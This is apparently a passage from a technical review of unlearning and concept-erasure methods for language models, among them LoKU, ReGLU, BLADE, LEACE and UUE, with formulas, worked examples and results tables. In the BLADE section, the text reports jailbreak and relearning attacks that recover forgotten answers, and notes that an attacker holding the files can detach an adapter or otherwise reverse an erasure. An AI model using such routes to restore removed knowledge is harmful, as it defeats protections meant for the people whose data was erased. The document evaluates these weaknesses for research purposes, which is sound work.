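With LoRA, the inverted hinge loss preserved utility better than ascent but needed more epochs, and several runs still failed. Cha and colleagues therefore replaced the adapter's usual starting values with a part of the weight matrix itself, chosen for its importance to the forget set. For each weight matrix W, the procedure is:

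1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary language-model loss on each forget example, square it and take the average. This gives every weight a number, its empirical *Fisher information*, which is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the probability of the forget text.
2. Do the same for the retain set, and divide the forget-set number by the retain-set number. The ratio is high for weights that matter to the forget set and not much to the retain set.
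3. Add up the ratios in each row of W and take the square root. Put the results on the diagonal of a matrix D.
4. Multiply W by D and split DW into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition. Keep the r largest pieces, written USVᵀ.
5. Set the starting adapter to B* = D⁻¹US^(1/2) and A* = S^(1/2)Vᵀ.
6. Subtract the starting adapter from the frozen weights: W* = W − B*A*.

B*A* is the best rank-r approximation to W when errors in the important rows count for more. Giving each weight its own importance would be more precise but would require slow iterative optimisation. Subtracting B*A* from W in the last step keeps the model's behaviour the same before training, because W* + B*A* = W.

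Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the adapter has rank one. Without the importance weights, the procedure would pick the larger entry, 2. If the importances in D are 1 and 3, DW has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the procedure picks the 3 instead. Dividing each row by its importance then gives B*A* the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves the frozen matrix W* with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

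### What remains without the adapter

Because of the subtraction, removing the adapter doesn't restore the layer's original output. In the example, the original layer returns (2, 1) for the input (1, 1). If unlearning reduces the adapter's only entry from 1 to 0.2, the layer returns (2, 0.2) with the adapter and (2, 0) without it.

Detaching a LoKU adapter therefore leaves W*, the original model with a rank-r piece missing from every adapted matrix. The procedure favours large components of W and has only one importance value per row, so the missing pieces contain more than the forget text and probably include weights that the model needs for ordinary language. Cha and colleagues measured utility and forgetting with the adapter attached, so it is unclear how well W* would work alone.

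Anyone who has the starting adapter can still easily recover the original model, since adding B*A* to W* gives W exactly. The starting adapter takes no more space than the trained one. A saved copy of the original model works just as well, and GPT-Neo's original weights are public. LoKU makes reversal less convenient, but it deletes the knowledge only if the holder keeps none of these files and nobody can recover the knowledge from W* or the trained adapter.

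### How much utility LoKU loses

For the 2.7-billion model, Cha and colleagues report these results, with adapters of rank 16 that contain 0.7% as many parameters as the model:

| Loss on the forget set | What was trained | Epochs | Reasoning (%) | Dialogue (F1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Inverted hinge | All weights | 6.6 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
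| Ascent | Adapter | 14.0 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| Ascent, Fisher start | Adapter | 6.8 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| Inverted hinge | Adapter | 17.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| Inverted hinge, Fisher start (LoKU) | Adapter | 10.3 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

Every method in the table also trained on the retain set. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

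LoKU clearly improves on a plain adapter with ascent. The Fisher start reduces the number of epochs with either loss, although with ascent it also damages the model faster. But the abstract's phrase "minimal impact" understates the loss of utility. Perplexity rose by 54% on this model, by 28% on the 1.3-billion model and by 35% on the smallest. Training all the weights with the same loss took more memory but changed perplexity by no more than 5% on any of the three.

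On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, LoKU barely changed overall model utility but often missed the retrained model's behaviour. With Phi-1.5B, Cha and colleagues tried four ranks on three sizes of forget set. Only one of the twelve combinations reached a forget quality above 0.05, the usual threshold. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of the authors, the results depended heavily on the rank:

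- At rank 4, the average probability of the right answer was 0.28 and forget quality was 0.29.
- At rank 8, the probability was 0.11 and forget quality about 4 × 10⁻⁷.
- At rank 16, the probability was 0.02 and forget quality about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The retrained model gave the right answer a probability of 0.15. Higher-rank adapters pushed the probability below that value, an overshoot that the loss permits. Cha and colleagues point out that a developer without a retrained model would not know when to stop.

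Model utility can also hide damage close to the forget set. After Phi-1.5B forgot 10% of the authors at rank 32, the overlap between its answers and the right answers about retained authors fell from 0.92 to 0.66, but model utility fell only from 0.52 to 0.51. Model utility is a harmonic mean, so the lowest scores dominate it, and the lowest scores here, on real authors and world facts, hardly changed.

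The same researchers also made the smallest GPT-Neo model forget four separate sets of 32 passages, one after another. The inverted hinge loss preserved reasoning, dialogue and perplexity better than gradient ascent throughout the sequence.

### ReGLU, an adapter guided by retained data

In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) question whether a weight can belong mainly to the forget set. Models often use the same weight for many unrelated concepts, so a weight with a high Fisher ratio may still be essential for something the retain sample doesn't cover. Their method, ReGLU, instead uses the vectors a layer produces.

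They pass samples of both datasets through the model and collect the outputs h = W₀x of each adapted layer. The averages of hhᵀ over the two samples, Cov_F for the forget set and Cov_R for the retain set, describe how strongly the outputs extend in each direction. ReGLU then computes

Cov_Δ = (1 − β) Cov_F − β Cov_R,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retained data count. If Q contains the r eigenvectors of Cov_Δ with the largest eigenvalues, the starting adapter is B = Q and A = QᵀW₀. It responds to the directions where forget outputs are large and retained outputs small.

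Suppose the outputs have two dimensions, and their average squares are 4 and 5 for the forget set and 1 and 9 for the retain set. With β = 0.5, the weighted difference is 1.5 in the first dimension and −2 in the second. ReGLU selects the first dimension because, although the forget outputs are larger in the second, the retain outputs are larger still there.

This adapter doesn't start at zero, so it changes the layer's output before training unless the developer subtracts its initial value from W₀, as in LoKU. Removing the adapter after that subtraction would again not restore the original model.

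The retained data also guide the training. Xiao and colleagues find the k main directions of the retained outputs, put them in a matrix P, and add the penalty

L_ROL = ‖BᵀP‖²

to the loss. Everything the adapter adds to the output is a combination of B's columns. If all the columns are at right angles to P, the adapter can't change the output along the main retained directions.

The protection is incomplete because the adapter can still respond to retained inputs and change their outputs in other directions. For example, it could turn retained outputs like (3, 0) into (3, 1) without any penalty. UUE instead uses a null-space constraint, which limits the inputs that the added part responds to.

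Xiao and colleagues report forget quality on TOFU as a base-10 logarithm, so the threshold of 0.05 becomes −1.3. They trained every method in the table with the inverted hinge loss.

| Model | Starting values | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | Fisher (LoKU) | −2.5 | −9.3 | −10.3 |
| Phi-1.5B | ReGLU | −0.1 | −5.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fisher (LoKU) | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 |
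| Llama-2-7B | ReGLU | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 |

ReGLU scores higher in every column but passes the threshold in only three of its six tests. The researchers considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility, then chose the one that had the best forget quality. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ReGLU loses less utility than LoKU. This choice also requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have.

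### BLADE

In BLADE, the adapter starts in the standard way and the changes concern the training. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, attach LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices and aim for uncertainty instead of a replacement token. The uncertainty of a prediction is its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

which is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The forget loss is

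L_forget = average over tokens of max(0, τ log V − H(p)),

with τ = 0.7. Once a token's entropy reaches 70% of the maximum, its loss and gradient are both zero, so training stops pushing on it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this corresponds to an even choice among about 1,400.

A prediction can meet the target even if the right token is still the most likely one. For example, it could give the right token 36% and spread the rest evenly over the other 31,999 tokens. In BLADE's experiments, however, training lowered the probability of the right answers far below 36%.

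Each round of training has two parts. In the inner loop, BLADE takes three steps on retained data alone, to repair damage from the previous round. The outer loop then takes one smaller step on

L_forget + λr + (ρ/2) max(0, r)², where r = L_retain − ε.

ε is the loss allowed on retained data, and r is the amount by which the model exceeds it. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the retained data are protected. When the model exceeds the limit, λ rises by ρ|r|. When the model is within the limit, λ falls at a tenth of that rate. With ρ = 0.1, exceeding the limit by 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, and reversing that increase takes ten steps at 0.5 below the limit. The formula therefore lets λ fall back slowly, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call this a permanent ratchet.

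The limit on retain loss can be loose. BLADE sets this limit, ε, as a multiple of the initial retain loss. The multiple is 0.85 on TOFU but 3.2 on the other two benchmarks, where the loss on retained data could more than triple without exceeding the limit.

The table below compares BLADE with retrained models. The scores for forgotten material are the probability of the right answer on TOFU, question-answering performance on MUSE, and overlap with the original wording on KnowUndo, a benchmark of copyrighted and private text. The scores for retained material are model utility on TOFU and the same measures on MUSE and KnowUndo.

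| Test | Forgotten: retrained | Forgotten: BLADE | Retained: retrained | Retained: BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, Llama 1B | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.591 | 0.593 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama 3B | 0.115 | 0.005 | 0.661 | 0.647 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | 0.303 | 0.089 | 0.687 | 0.638 |
| MUSE, news | 0.324 | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.490 |
| KnowUndo, copyright | 0.205 | 0.040 | 0.343 | 0.332 |
| KnowUndo, privacy | 0.378 | about 0.13 | 0.570 | about 0.61 |

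On the smaller TOFU model, utility is within 0.002 of the retrained model's for every size of forget set. More retained knowledge is lost on MUSE, 7% for the books and 11% for the news articles. On the privacy data, BLADE keeps 87% of the original model's score on retained text, which is still better than the retrained model's score.

On four of the six tests and on the privacy data, BLADE uses the adapter to push the forgotten material well below the retrained level. This raises the paper's main score, a harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. On the 1B TOFU model, BLADE scores about 0.80, while the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal, scores 0.66 to 0.68. BLADE sometimes answers a forgotten question with a string of meaningless tokens, which makes that question easy to identify. Its PrivLeak scores, between 50 and 88, also indicate too much forgetting by the benchmark's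 definition. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues take these scores as evidence of clean forgetting because the model does well on retained data, but that doesn't make the forgotten data less conspicuous.

BLADE has the opposite problem on the news articles, where its model answers questions about the forgotten articles much better than the retrained model does. PDU (2025), which also limits the loss on retained data but changes all the weights, scores slightly better overall on this test, 0.577 against 0.544. It also leads on two of the three forget sets with the larger TOFU model. The news test may be hard because both datasets consist of BBC articles with very similar word frequencies.

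BLADE outperformed PDU when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made the model forget four sets of news articles in sequence. BLADE's overall score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55, while PDU's fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two requests. BLADE's score also stayed in that range when they made a single forget set four times as large. This is good evidence that BLADE can handle repeated requests without ruining the model, although they used only one dataset and compared BLADE with only one other method, and the model kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to forget from the start.

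### Does low rank limit the damage?

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that low rank protects the model because a small adapter can't make a large, disruptive change. They tested this on the Harry Potter books by training all the weights, instead of an adapter, with BLADE's losses. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.658 to 0.306. They ran this test only once and changed nothing else, so the full model trained with step sizes chosen for an adapter. Smaller steps might have done less damage.

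Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument mathematically in *LUNE*, which trains an adapter on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", without any retained data. To a first approximation, a training step on the adapter applies only the part of the full gradient that fits the adapter's low-rank form. Liu and colleagues conclude that training largely preserves abilities that lie in other directions.

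Low rank limits the number of directions that change, but not the size of the change. Multiplying BA by 100 leaves its rank the same and makes its effect 100 times as large. A rank-8 adapter in a layer with 4,096 inputs has no effect along 4,088 input directions, but almost every hidden representation has some component in the remaining eight. If those eight directions also matter for retained text, the adapter will damage the model's performance on that text.

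In the LoKU experiments, training an adapter with gradient ascent raised the largest model's perplexity from 10.4 to 61.1, while training all the weights with the inverted hinge loss barely changed it. Low rank may reduce side effects under some losses and step sizes, but a developer can't rely on it without a suitable loss and retained data.

### Reversible or irreversible

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list easy rollback among BLADE's benefits because disabling the adapters restores the original model, which helps with debugging and later requests. Liu and colleagues also describe LUNE's updates as reversible. *Erase to Retain* (2025), which applies LoRA to medical image segmentation, calls its forgetting irreversible, even though it also freezes the main body of the network (the backbone).

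The construction supports the first description, because W₀ never changes and BA can be removed. Someone with the model could make reversal harder by merging the adapter into the weights and deleting every copy of the adapter and the original weights, but the difficulty would then come from the deletion, not the training. LoKU is a partial exception because its frozen weights differ from the original ones, though the originals can still be recovered using the starting adapter or a saved copy of the model.

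In BLADE's security tests, two standard jailbreak prompts extracted forgotten answers from the 1B model in fewer than 3% of attempts, which is useful evidence about attackers who can only send questions. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tested relearning by an attacker who has the weights. One epoch of training on the forget set lowered BLADE's overall score by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU. Some of that drop is ordinary learning, and giving a retrained model the same epoch would show how much. But while the adapter is a separate part, an attacker with the files can switch it off instead, which requires neither the forget set nor any training.

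## LEACE, a linear map that removes a concept

Training an adapter takes repeated passes over the forget set, whereas LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a formula to compute its map directly from averages over labelled examples. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) set out to erase a *concept*, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden representations, rather than a set of examples. They wanted to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender or race, and to measure how much a model relies on a concept by removing it and seeing what gets worse.

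### When a concept is erased

Let X be the hidden representation of an example and Z its label for the concept, such as the gender of the person in a biography. A linear classifier multiplies X by a matrix, adds a constant and predicts Z from the resulting scores. Belrose and colleagues count the concept as erased if no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best classifier that ignores X and gives every example the same scores. This must hold for every convex loss, including those of logistic and least-squares regression. They call the condition *linear guardedness* and prove that it is equivalent to each of two simpler ones:

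- Every class has the same mean representation: E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for each class j.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z, so the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is zero.

To see why these two agree, write Z as a list of indicators, where Z_j is 1 if the example belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z_j = 1) × (E[X_i | Z_j = 1] − E[X_i]).

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariances are all zero exactly when the means are all equal.

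If all classes have the same mean, a linear classifier with a convex loss can do no better than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which for a linear classifier is the score of the class's mean. A constant guess that gives every example the score of the shared mean therefore does at least as well as the classifier. If the means differ, the gradient of the logistic loss at the best constant guess is not zero, so a small change to the weights improves on it.

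The theorem concerns average loss, so a linear classifier can still be somewhat more accurate than chance. Suppose the representation is a single number, with values 2, −1 and −1 for three men and 1, 1 and −2 for three women. Both means are zero, yet the rule "woman if positive, man if negative" is right four times out of six. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because its loss on these data is lowest when the weight is zero.

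### The formula

An eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b changes the cross-covariance from Σ_XZ to PΣ_XZ. It therefore erases the concept exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else as well. LEACE is the eraser with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². If μ is the mean of X and Σ its covariance matrix, the formula is

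r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) *whitens* the data, which means that they vary equally in all directions and their components are uncorrelated. The matrix Π is an ordinary projection that keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

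For a concept with two values, Σ_XZ reduces to a single vector c, and the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c × cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

Take two-dimensional data with mean zero, equal numbers of women (Z = 1) and men (Z = −1), and c = (1, 0). The women's mean is then (1, 0) and the men's (−1, 0). Let Σ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that Σ⁻¹ has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). This gives cᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 2/3, so

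r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂/2, 0) = (x₂/2, x₂).

Both means are now (0, 0). Setting x₁ to zero would also erase gender, with a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. The LEACE map has a smaller mean squared change, E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because it replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂, instead of with zero. This works because x₂ is correlated with x₁ but has no linear relation to gender.

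Setting x₁ to zero is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point at a right angle onto the vertical axis. LEACE also moves each point horizontally, but onto the slanted line x₁ = x₂/2. This is an *oblique* projection, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE remains the best map even if errors in some dimensions count more than errors in others. A concept with k classes takes up at most k − 1 dimensions, so LEACE deletes no more than that.

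### Earlier projections

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presented iterative null-space projection. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the representations onto the null space of its weights, which contains the directions that don't affect the classifier's output. One round is usually not enough, so the developer trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the procedure. In the example above, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). Deleting that direction moves the women's mean to (0.2, 0.4) and the men's to (−0.2, −0.4), so a new classifier can still use the difference. A second round would delete everything left, because the example has only two dimensions.

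Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, instead projected out the direction between the two class means. One such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the similarities between other words less. The later theorem explains this result, since their projection makes the class means equal. In the example, their projection sets x₁ to zero.

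Erasing all information about gender is often undesirable. A language model shouldn't assume that a nurse is a woman, but it should continue with "her" if the text has already used "she". Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to remove only the stereotype. They measured the bias of a noun as

log(p_he / p_she, with the noun visible) − log(p_he / p_she, with the noun masked),

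where p_he and p_she are the probabilities that a model gives to the male and female pronouns. They then trained a probe that rotates the hidden representation and assigns two weights to each rotated dimension, one for its importance to this bias and one for its importance to the gender that a pronoun states. Bias took up between 18 and 80 dimensions, depending on the model. Their filter replaces the dimensions that matter for bias with constants, except those that matter more for factual gender, and then rotates the vector back.

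Filtering the last two layers of BERT-large, a model that fills in masked words, reduced the mean squared bias of 104 gender-neutral nouns, mostly professions, from 0.099 to 0.020. For 26 gendered nouns, where it ideally would not fall, it went from 1.363 to 0.755, or to 0.267 without the exception for factual gender. Accuracy at filling in masked words barely changed, from 51.6% to 51.0%. The exception clearly helped preserve factual gender, but the model still lost almost half of that signal.

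Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) pursued the same aim in *Dual Debiasing* with an edit based on LEACE. In each of eight feed-forward layers, the edit removed at least 99.0% of the covariance with stereotypical gender, but also between 57.0% and 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender. The two kinds of information evidently share many directions, and a projection that fully deletes a shared direction removes both kinds of information along it.

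### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They erased gender from BERT's last-layer representations and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict gender from the result. The classifier performed at chance, and LEACE had changed the representations only slightly. Another method, which searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close to this result but took about a hundred times as long.

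They also measured how erasure affected a classifier that predicts professions. The gap in the table is the difference between how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of women and of men in the same profession, combined over all professions as a root mean square.

| Representations and classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 0.198 |
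| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier retrained | 78.1 | 0.158 |

With the existing classifier, the gap fell by more than half and accuracy fell by two points. But retraining that classifier on the erased representations undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, because LEACE makes the mean representation the same for all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within a single profession.

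### Leakage among people with the same task label

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study this weakness in medical data. A hospital might want to share the hidden representations of chest X-rays so that other hospitals can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients have a chest tube. The paper distinguishes what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube from what the representation adds among patients with the same diagnosis. It calls the addition *conditional leakage*.

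They prove that an eraser can't meet both standards while keeping a linear signal for the task, provided that the tube and the diagnosis are associated. Suppose the erased representation reveals nothing linear about the tube within either diagnosis. Its mean is then m₁ for all patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for all others. If a proportion π₁ of patients with a tube and π₀ of those without one have the diagnosis, the means of the tube and no-tube groups differ by

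(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE requires this difference to be zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, m₁ must equal m₀. A linear classifier can therefore no longer detect the diagnosis.

For example, suppose 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and a score is 1 point higher, on average, for patients with a collapsed lung. To give patients with and without a tube the same mean score, LEACE must make the score 0.6 points lower for patients with a tube than for other patients with the same diagnosis, assuming the difference is the same with and without a collapsed lung. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to guess who has a tube.

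He and colleagues applied LEACE to four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and conditional leakage remained in all four models. On the X-rays, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who looked at the whole population did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. The whole-population result could therefore be mistaken for evidence of safety.

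Testing LEACE on the data used to compute it provides no evidence, because a linear classifier fitted to those data must give every example the same score. A useful test needs new examples, for which this result isn't guaranteed.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of over the whole population. On the X-rays, it regained most of the linear task performance that LEACE lost, and its conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. It is designed to let an attacker infer the tube from the diagnosis, so it suits cases where the recipient is entitled to know the diagnosis.

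### Preserving the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which adds a requirement to LEACE. The map must still delete the cross-covariance with the concept, but it must also leave the cross-covariance with a chosen task unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example, let the representation's covariance with a task label be (1, 1). LEACE turns this into (0.5, 1). A map that sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (1, 1) unchanged must be

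r(x) = (x₂, x₂),

which has a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.5. No such map exists if the concept and the task have their covariance along the same direction.

SPLINCE and LEACE preserve the same information here, because SPLINCE's output (x₂, x₂) and LEACE's output (x₂/2, x₂) can each be computed from the other. A new linear classifier trained without any penalty on its weights can therefore do equally well on either. The difference matters for a classifier or frozen layer already fitted to the original representations, since SPLINCE maintains the covariance that the classifier or layer relies on. Because SPLINCE satisfies LEACE's condition and keeps the task signal, the proof by He and colleagues also implies that it must leave some conditional leakage whenever the task and the concept are associated.

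Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, transform the representations before erasure so that the concept and the task overlap less. This raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points across the erasers and datasets they tested, with similar levels of leakage. The method requires another optimisation step, so it is less simple than LEACE.

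### Nonlinear recovery

A nonlinear classifier may still detect a concept when the class means are equal. Suppose the representation is 0 for every man and either −1 or 1, equally often, for women. Both means are zero, but the absolute value of the representation separates the groups perfectly. A feed-forward network in the next transformer block can compute the absolute value as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a linear classifier can then predict gender from the output. So later layers can rebuild a concept that LEACE has erased from an earlier layer.

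*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that attempts to erase nonlinear information. It trains a neural network to predict the concept, then uses the network's gradient to move each representation towards the decision boundary. It then repeats the process with a new network. Unlike repeated null-space projection, this doesn't remove a dimension in every round. But it requires training a series of networks, whereas LEACE uses a single formula, and a network outside that series may still be able to predict the concept.

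Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without ruining the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. Earlier erasers designed for one family of nonlinear classifiers did not work well against others. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be computationally infeasible.

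### Concept scrubbing

To keep later layers from restoring linear information, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE throughout the model, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*:

1. Compute the inputs to the first block for a set of labelled text.
2. Calculate the LEACE map from those inputs and the labels.
3. Apply the map, then run the block on the erased inputs.
4. Treat the output as the input to the next block and repeat until the last one.

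The order matters because erasing a concept at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Maps computed separately, each from the original model, might not fit the changed representations.

Iterative null-space projection removes too much to be used this way. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in a layer, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, accuracy fell most at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with the iterative method. They attribute the difference to damage from the hundreds of extra dimensions the iterative method deleted.

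The concept scrubbing experiments used seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. The maps were calculated from about 4 million tokens, with part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger, and tested on another 4 million. The experiments compared LEACE with SAL, which deletes the same directions by orthogonal projection, and with deleting the same number of random directions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from guessing each token by its frequency alone.

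| Model | Original | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

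Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech, and that LEACE does less unrelated damage than SAL. The comparison with SAL is convincing, because both methods erase the concept and LEACE has the lower loss on every model. It is less clear how much of LEACE's effect comes from losing information about parts of speech. Random directions usually contain little of the variation in a representation, so deleting them is a much milder change than applying LEACE. Three of the Pythia models also ended up worse than guessing by frequency, so they no longer worked as language models.

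Oblique projections can also lengthen individual vectors. In some early runs, the hidden representations grew from layer to layer until the model returned no valid numbers. Mixing the LEACE map with SAL's orthogonal projection prevented this. Both maps send Σ_XZ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

### Steering, inversion and removal

Developers often control language models by *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the hidden representation or deletes the representation's component along a vector. Steering can erase a concept by deleting the component along s, the vector of length 1 that points from the mean representation of texts without the concept to the mean representation of texts with it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this equals LEACE if the hidden representations have mean zero, variance 1 in every dimension and no correlations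 between dimensions. Real representations rarely meet these conditions. In the two-dimensional example, steering would set x₁ to zero, which produces a mean squared change of 2, larger than LEACE's.

Subtracting the same component twice reverses the concept instead of erasing it. Gaintseva and colleagues derive the version of this that changes the data least, LEACE-Switch, by doubling the term that LEACE subtracts. In the example it gives

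(x₁, x₂) → (x₂ − x₁, x₂).

It sends (3, 2) to (−1, 2), and applying it again gives back (3, 2). (MidSteer itself extends the idea to pairs of concepts that don't cover the whole dataset.)

Like other projections, LEACE has no inverse. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this is necessary, since a linear classifier could still recover the concept after an invertible linear map. The lack of an inverse gives some protection to the hospital that shares erased X-ray representations, because recipients never get the originals.

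Anyone who has the whole system can remove the map, or the maps at every layer if concept scrubbing was used, and get the original model back. A proof that the map has no inverse therefore doesn't show that the concept is permanently gone from the system.

Gaintseva and colleagues note that a developer can also merge such maps into neighbouring weight matrices. This is harder to reverse than a merged LoRA, where subtracting a copy of the adapter recovers the weights. Suppose the next layer has a row of weights (4, 1), which computes 4x₁ + x₂. LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂/2, so the row now computes 4(x₂/2) + x₂ = 3x₂, and the merged row is (0, 3). A row of (2, 2) also becomes (0, 3), so someone who has both the merged weights and the map still can't calculate the original row without other information, such as a saved copy of the original model.

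### Concepts and documents

LEACE needs a label for every example used to calculate the map. Examples can be labeled for gender and part of speech, and for many of the concepts that closed-form edits remove from image generators. A request to forget a document or a fact does not come with such labels.

A developer could give passages from the document the label 1 and all other text the label 0. LEACE would then give both groups the same mean representation in the chosen layer, making it harder for a linear classifier to recognise the document. But the model can repeat what it learned from a document without recognising it. The weights that link an author's name to her birthplace would stay the same, and the representations of the name and the birthplace could still differ from those of other names and places.

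Belrose and colleagues call for testing concepts much narrower than parts of speech and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Their experiments involve broad properties that appear throughout a text, so they provide little evidence about forgetting a particular person or book. UUE also uses a linear map on a frozen model, but fits it to the documents the developer wants the model to forget.

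## UUE, a linear adapter that spares retained data

UUE (Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing) needs no labels, only a forget set and a retain set. "Untargeted" means the developer doesn't choose a replacement answer. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues freeze a language model and insert a square matrix U after the feed-forward network in several middle blocks, the same position as EUL's layer. If the network's output for a token is h, the rest of the block receives Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and a formula then gives the change to U that should make the model forget.

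For an input vector x, the original block returns x + h and the adapted block returns x + Uh, so the adapter has no effect on information already in x.

### A constraint borrowed from fact editing

UUE protects retained data with a technique from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for correcting facts in language models. *AlphaEdit* treats the last matrix W of a feed-forward network as a store of facts. For example, W maps a vector that represents "The latest Olympic Games were held in" to a vector that represents "Paris". To change one fact without disturbing others, *AlphaEdit* collects the input vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. It allows only changes Δ to W for which ΔK₀ is nearly zero, so that (W + Δ)K₀ stays nearly equal to WK₀.

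*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) applied several fact editors to unlearning, with a refusal or an empty response as the new "fact". Some removed pre-trained knowledge well, but two older editors without AlphaEdit's constraint could leave the model unusable. Wang and colleagues keep the constraint and almost the same formula, but store the change in a detachable matrix instead of in W.

### Directions that retained data hardly use

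Let H_R be a matrix with one column for each token of the retain set, containing the feed-forward output for that token. Its Gram matrix is H_R H_Rᵀ. Each eigenvector w of this matrix is a direction, and its eigenvalue is

v = Σ (w·h)²,

summed over all retained tokens. A small eigenvalue means that the retained outputs have almost no component along w.

UUE keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ, normally 0.01. They span the *near-null space* of the retained data. If these eigenvectors are the columns of W₂, the matrix N = W₂W₂ᵀ projects onto that space. UUE requires the change E to satisfy E = EN, so E acts only on the part of h in the near-null space.

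This limits the effect on retained data. Writing ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries,

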